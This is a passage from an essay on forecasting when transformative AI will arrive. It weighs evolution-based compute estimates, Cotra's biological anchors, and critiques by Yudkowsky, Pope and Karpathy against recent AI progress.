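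| Training PaLM, for comparison | 2.5 × 10^24 |

With the last saving, the K computer would need only about one second, which is clearly too little. A saving of 17 orders of magnitude would bring the total within reach of a 2022 training run, but no biological evidence shows whether a saving that large is realistic. The estimates make it very unlikely that anyone will copy evolution step by step, but they can't show how much less computation a better method would need.

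### Yudkowsky's objection to biological estimates

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks such calculations are useless for forecasting. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he discusses a later forecast of Moravec's, from 1988. Moravec estimated from the retina that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

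Yudkowsky argues that the computing power needed to build a mind depends on how much engineers know about building one. We can graph the computing power available each year, but we can't graph that knowledge or how much computing power a given level of it would save. Moravec based his forecast on the graph of available computing power.

A later forecaster might reply that Moravec counted only the computation needed to run a brain and left out the computation needed to design one. Yudkowsky recalls someone making this correction in about 2006 and estimating that all of evolution took roughly 10^43 operations. He thinks the correction repeats Moravec's mistake. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI should arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. This is obviously absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they use computation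 just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

He gives speed as an example of such a difference. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps a second, one after another. It can imitate parallel work by doing the steps in turn, but slow parts working in parallel can't in general imitate a long chain of steps where each depends on the last. Some tasks that take a brain an enormous number of operations might therefore take a computer very few.

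This objection challenges the numbers and doesn't count against premise 4. Yudkowsky is confident that engineers could build a mind as capable as a human's with less computation than a brain uses. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute, reports that he also expected AI earlier than Cotra did. He objects that evolution can't be used to predict when AI will arrive.

One reply is that the estimates were meant to set limits on the date, not to predict it. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's method on these grounds while accepting most of the criticisms. The evolution estimate suits this purpose better than Moravec's, because knowing how fast a brain runs doesn't help an engineer who doesn't know what to run. Mutation and selection can work without anyone understanding the result. So if evolution was not unusually lucky and the simulated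 world was good enough, 10^41 operations should be sufficient, and a cleverer method would need fewer.

The reply is sound, but the limit is too high to be much use in practice. Cotra gave the evolution estimate a weight of only 10%. Most of her forecast rested on estimates between 10^32 and 10^37 operations, which she derived from the speed of the human brain and the way neural networks improve with training. Her lowest estimate, about 10^28, was based on the computation a human brain performs by age 32. The highest estimate is ten trillion times the lowest, so the answer depends largely on the choice of biological comparison.

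Her forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. A retrospective from the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) says her report correctly predicted the value of training ever larger models, but that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". It puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If the earlier dates prove right, engineers will have needed less computation than her central estimate, and far less than evolution used.

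### Pope and Karpathy on different kinds of learning

Even with a better count of operations, evolution might be the wrong process to compare with AI training. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls it "a very bad reference class". He argues that even if a brain adjusts itself only twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation. In most species, everything learned in that time is lost when the animal dies, and the next generation gets only a slightly different mix of genes.

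Human culture partly fixed this problem by letting people pass on some of what they learn. Pope calculates that even if they pass on only a ten-thousandth of it, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers never had the problem, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result, instead of deleting billions of separately trained learners and keeping only a small change to the design.

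Pope was arguing against people who expect a sudden leap in AI abilities because human abilities made one. His explanation also bears on how hard intelligence is to create, though he wasn't discussing that question. If evolution was slow mainly because each generation had to start learning from scratch, the hundreds of millions of years between the first brains and humans are a poor guide to how long engineers will take.

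Pope's conclusion that we should ignore evolution altogether goes too far when the question is how hard intelligence is to produce. He says we can do this if we understand why human abilities leapt ahead and the cause is absent from AI. That is a reasonable rule for predicting sudden leaps, but the argument from problem difficulty doesn't require AI training to resemble evolution. The argument is only that if a poor search method found intelligence, a better one should find it too. The difference Pope describes between evolution and AI training strengthens this inference, as long as evolution didn't find intelligence by luck.

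Karpathy's doubts concern what each process produces. In the interview with Patel, he called language models "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals. He described their training on text as "crappy evolution" because it is a practical way to give a system some built-in knowledge and ability before it learns anything else.

Patel objected that evolution doesn't supply much knowledge. The genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must have produced an algorithm for learning. Human DNA has about three billion letters, or one for every 29 neurons in the brain, and each neuron has thousands of connections. Karpathy agreed that the genome must compress a great deal. He added that training on text teaches a model both facts and general ways of solving problems, which he would like to separate from the facts.

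The size of the genome is better evidence than any date in the Cambrian that the algorithm is compact. But a compact algorithm may still be very hard to find. A password of 20 random characters is short, yet nobody could guess it. So even if the algorithm is simple, as Patel suggests it might be, engineers may not discover it soon.

Karpathy's experience illustrates how much the starting point matters. In OpenAI's early years, he worked on a program that was supposed to learn to use a computer by trial and error. It pressed keys and clicked the mouse more or less at random, and it succeeded so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. He now thinks the project came far too early. Developers have since made progress with such programs by starting from a language model that has already learned a great deal from text, although this approach looks less like an animal learning from scratch.

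### AI systems as direct evidence

By late 2026, AI systems could solve research-level problems in mathematics and write a large share of the software at some companies, usually under human supervision. Robots have improved more slowly and still have difficulty handling unfamiliar objects in an ordinary home. Developers made this progress without simulating the history of life. These results are much better evidence about engineering than fossils are, because they show directly what engineers can build and what it costs.

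The uneven progress fits part of what Brooks claimed, that movement and perception are harder than reasoning. Engineers have found it easier to automate much of mathematics than to build a robot as agile as a squirrel. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* describes the same pattern in earlier decades. By the 1970s, programs could draw inferences and play games at a modest human level, while on similar computers a single image could fill the memory and take hours to analyse. The essay's explanation is that people calculate laboriously, so a machine can match them more easily at arithmetic than at vision, which uses one of the most highly developed parts of the brain.

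But Brooks also thought that engineers would have to solve sensing and movement first. Language models are strong evidence against that, because they can reason and use language without bodies. They are also a problem for the way Patel used Sutton's squirrel. On that view, engineers would build a squirrel's intelligence and then add the small remaining part that makes us human, but they have built much of what seems distinctively human without yet matching a squirrel's intelligence.

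Engineers could build language models because people had already written down so much of what they know. Cambrian animals had no written knowledge to learn from, so the success of language models is not evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Engineers may be benefiting from a very lucky history, in which case building AI could be fairly easy even if almost no other planet ever produces anyone who could try.
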